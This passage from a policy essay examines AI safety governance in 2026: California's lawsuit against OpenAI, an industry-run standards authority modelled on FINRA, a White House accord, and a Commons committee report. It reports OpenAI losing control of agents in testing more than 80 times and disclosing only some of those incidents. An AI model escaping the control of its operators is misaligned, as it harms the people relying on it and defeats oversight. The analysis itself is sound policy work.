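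A company could conclude from the suit that specific safety promises are legally riskier than vague ones. Governments can avoid this problem by making the promises compulsory. Bonta had already obtained some from OpenAI in 2025. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites POLITICO, a binding agreement required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. OpenAI accepted because it needed the state's approval to restructure, and no professional body has had that kind of leverage over a frontier developer.

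The civil penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation per defendant, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The court could reach a far larger sum by counting violations another way, such as by the number of customers the company misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and a judge to order changes to its practices. Such an order could set testing requirements that no standards organisation has yet written.

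OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said in response that California's lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Pusateri added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

Even if every laboratory has the problem, that may not excuse any of them. In a 1932 case, two tugboats had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to hear the forecast. Few tugs carried them then, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. The principle comes from negligence law and does not decide Bonta's case, but it means that frontier developers cannot safely assume that following their industry's common practice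 will count as reasonable care.

A few days before Bonta, four non-profits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also begins with the developers' own statements, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI will go "really, really badly". The non-profits argue that the companies cannot reliably control their systems and that a court must stop them.

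The non-profits also quote a filing in which Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to insure the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers have helped to enforce engineering standards, but if nobody can insure against a catastrophe, insurers cannot require precautions against it as a condition of cover.

### The standards body that the companies want

While the professional bodies were finishing their standards, three frontier developers began planning an organisation to write standards of their own. *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, traces the idea to 14 July, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers, and preferred that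 model to a new federal agency.

Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator to check the safety of AI models with help from industry. The plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

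OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create an AI standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies have tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

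The reported tasks are quite specific:

- support outside testing of models before their release
- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- turn the laboratories' earlier voluntary promises into definite practices
- decide what qualifications independent auditors need.

The working group has not settled whether the Authority should also test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but 李 reports that some members of the group doubt CAISI has the resources to keep up. The group also has not settled how companies would join. Meta and many developers of downloadable models would probably be outside the first round of evaluations, although the Authority's standards might apply to them once their models became capable enough.

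According to 金融界, the companies want concrete tests and audits instead of general ethical principles. That is a fair criticism of much of what IEEE and ACM have published. Three of the four tasks overlap with work that professional bodies already do or have planned. For example, the BCS-led consortium is writing a skills framework for people who assess AI. The developers apparently decided to start a new organisation anyway.

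Two possible scientific advisers are Paul Christiano, who was on IEEE's superintelligence committee in 2016 as a doctoral student, and Beth Barnes, who founded METR. The companies had reportedly not yet approached everyone on their list. If Christiano accepts, the ideas in IEEE's abandoned chapter could reach the developers through a body unconnected to IEEE.

OpenAI has argued for industry standards. In its policy proposals, it promised to build a voluntary effort now, "with or without government support". It also wants countries to agree on how to measure AI's capabilities, preserve human control and decide when development should slow down or stop. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* compares shared standards among frontier laboratories to building codes and fire standards, which have saved many lives.

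The comparison with building codes is good, but it does not support the plan for an Authority without government oversight. Building codes save lives largely because cities and states write them into law and send inspectors. A builder who thinks the fire code is too strict cannot avoid it by leaving the organisation that wrote it.

### What FINRA can do and the others cannot

FINRA resembles a professional body in that it is a private organisation funded by its member firms, but its power comes from federal law. A 1938 act and later amendments require nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public to belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only one for ordinary brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

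| | FINRA | IEEE and ACM | The planned Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to join | Nearly all firms that sell securities to the public | Nobody | Unsettled |
| Whom it can punish | Member firms and the people who work for them | Individual members | Unsettled |
| Heaviest penalty | Exclusion from the industry | Expulsion from the society | Unsettled |
| Who oversees it | The SEC | Its own elected leaders | No government body |

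FINRA can bar a broker from working for any member firm, and almost every firm that might employ a broker is a member. It also sets examinations that brokers have to pass, so it does for them roughly what a licensing board does for civil engineers. ACM can expel a programmer, but expulsion doesn't prevent the programmer from continuing in the same job.

Suppose the new Authority's auditors decide that a model is too dangerous to release, but its developer expects to earn billions from it. The developer could resign from the Authority and release the model the same day, unless the Authority had FINRA's legal backing. In that case, a developer that ignored the decision could lose the right to sell any AI.

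A company that resigned would face questions from customers, investors and reporters. The companies could make resigning harder by signing a contract with large penalties and a long notice period, though it would not bind a company that never signed. Such a contract might work for three companies that watch one another closely. It would also go further than IEEE or ACM can, because those societies have individual members and no agreements with the developers about releasing models.

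### The White House accord

In September the Trump administration settled for something weaker, a voluntary agreement. On the 29th, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Zuckerberg, Huang, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had signed. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) describes four recommendations. Developers should have strong internal controls that track dangerous capabilities and can block cyberattacks, a dedicated team in charge of those controls, and an outside auditor to check that the controls work. An independent board committee should oversee the team, read the auditor's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

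Several of the companies already did some of what the accord requires. Huang and Zuckerberg had reportedly helped to stop the plan for a regulator but were willing to sign the accord, which suggests that it demands little that they disliked. Each company chooses its own auditor, and the accord has no provision for anyone outside the company to act if the board committee ignores the auditor's findings.

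The accord resembles some of what engineers had recommended. IEEE's superintelligence committee wanted impartial review boards in 2016, and the EU's Code of Practice gives similar jobs to boards, risk officers and auditors. But financial regulation has made audit committees normal in large companies for decades, so the White House could easily have taken the idea from there.

The signatories' representatives are supposed to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. Deutscher cites AIUC-1 as an example of existing work. A start-up released this standard for auditing AI safety in 2025, with advice from AI companies and more than 250 executives at large firms. Professional bodies have run standards procedures for a century, but a small company can publish a standard much faster and may be closer to the customers who need it.

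### The argument over self-regulation

Self-regulation has some advantages. Frontier developers have the most capable models, often months before anyone else can see them, and employ many of the people who understand how those models fail. They can also change a rule in weeks, while IEEE allows up to four years for a project. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that laboratories should begin designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. If a law comes later, legislators can build on something that companies have already tried. Much of the boiler code began as rules that an insurer and a trade association had written for themselves.

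In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, Steele (2026) uses the history of financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. FINRA supports this argument, because it works under a federal agency that can reject its rules. The AI companies want to copy FINRA when no equivalent agency exists for AI.

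Bill Gates also said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, criticised the idea at a conference in Amsterdam, Stan reported. Three policy experts were less hostile in July, writing in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that industry and government might soon agree on a FINRA-style regulator, and that its success would depend on its design. The government has since withdrawn from designing it, at least for now.

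Some critics inside the industry told The Information that the Authority could become a barrier to competitors, especially developers of downloadable models who had no part in writing its standards. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier safety group founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, thought that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation mainly to respond to public concern.

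Engineers have already seen a standard used against a competitor. In the 1970s a company called Hydrolevel sold a device that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive at its main rival helped run the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the boiler code. He and the subcommittee's chairman arranged for ASME to issue a letter implying that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe, and the rival's salespeople showed it to customers. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law, even though the society had not approved the scheme. ASME's public procedure and members from many industries did not prevent this abuse, so an authority founded by three companies that sell competing products would need much stronger protection.

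Such an authority may still be worth having if the alternative is no rules for several years, because even weak rules could prevent some accidents. The risk is that legislators will think the Authority has solved the problem and stop working on anything stronger. This is also a reason to judge it by the powers it eventually gets rather than by the people on its board.

### What the House of Commons committee found missing

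On 18 November 2026 British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took up the same problem in *Guardrails for growth*. Britain has relied mainly on voluntary cooperation. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release when developers agree to provide them, and the committee called this work invaluable. But the institute is not a regulator. The MPs pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model in time, that a developer will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act when the institute and the developer disagree about a risk.

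The committee listed ten gaps in British law and policy. Four are about powers and legal rights. The state cannot demand access to a model, cannot restrict or stop its deployment, and offers too little to people who are harmed and to whistleblowers. Others concern evidence, such as independent checks on safety claims, proof of safety before release, and compulsory incident reports. The rest include undefined levels of acceptable risk, weak controls on training and internal use, and too few safeguards for models that developers cannot recall after release.

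Professional bodies could help fill the gaps in evidence. They know how to write test methods, agree on a format for incident reports and set qualifications for independent assessors. BCS is already working on such qualifications. Professional bodies cannot fill the gaps in powers, and the committee was clear that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide how much risk society should accept. This is a better division of labour than the EU's, which has left engineers to help decide which risks are "acceptable".

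The MPs recommended combining several approaches, including targeted laws, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and an international convention on AI safety. They also admitted that Britain's reach is limited because most of the companies that build the most advanced models are in the United States or China. Britain could refuse to let a company sell a dangerous model there, but it would have much less influence over what the company trains in California. The report is not binding, and the government may reject its recommendations.

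### Methods borrowed from other engineers

The evidence so far may understate the professions' influence, because norms can spread without formal certification or citation. An engineer who joins an AI company from aviation brings habits such as writing down what could go wrong before starting. Frontier developers have borrowed several methods from older branches of engineering, and the most important is probably the safety case.

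A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain extended the method to offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people. Platform operators must identify the major hazards, explain how they control each one, and support the explanation with calculations and tests. Google DeepMind has included safety cases in its framework for frontier models, and Anthropic has published sketches of safety cases for a model much more capable than those it had in 2024. For example, a developer might argue that a model cannot help make a pathogen, or that it could but safeguards would prevent it from doing so. Each claim needs its own evidence, so the developer can see where the argument is weak.

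The method has clearly influenced how these companies think. They adopted it before any law required them to, which counts in favour of professional norms. However, AI safety researchers and the British government's institute did most of the work of adapting it, and IEEE and ACM had little visible part.

The companies also left out the regulator's approval, which gives a safety case its force. An oil company cannot operate a platform until a regulator accepts its safety case, whereas an AI developer usually writes the case, judges it and decides whether to go ahead. Someone inside the company may argue hard against a weak case, but executives who want to release the model make the final decision. The Commons committee's proposal to require evidence before release would bring AI closer to the original method.

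Incident reporting is another borrowed practice. American pilots can report mistakes confidentially to a NASA-run system, and the aviation regulator generally does not punish them for unintentional errors they report promptly. Separate government investigators have the legal power to examine serious accidents. Together, the reports and investigations give airlines a good picture of both near misses and accidents.

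OpenAI followed part of this model after the Hugging Face attack. It let three outside investigators read its agents' transcripts and publish embarrassing findings. This is some of the best evidence that engineering norms affect a frontier developer, because a company that cared only about its reputation could have released a short statement and kept the records to itself. But according to Xinhua, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents it acknowledged to California's investigators. Some of the others may have been minor, but outsiders cannot tell because OpenAI decided which ones to describe.

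Bonta, the California Attorney General, also alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation. He says the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, information that was already public and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has worked constructively with his office. If he is right, the company was more open with investigators it had invited than with the one who could take it to court, a choice that airlines do not have.
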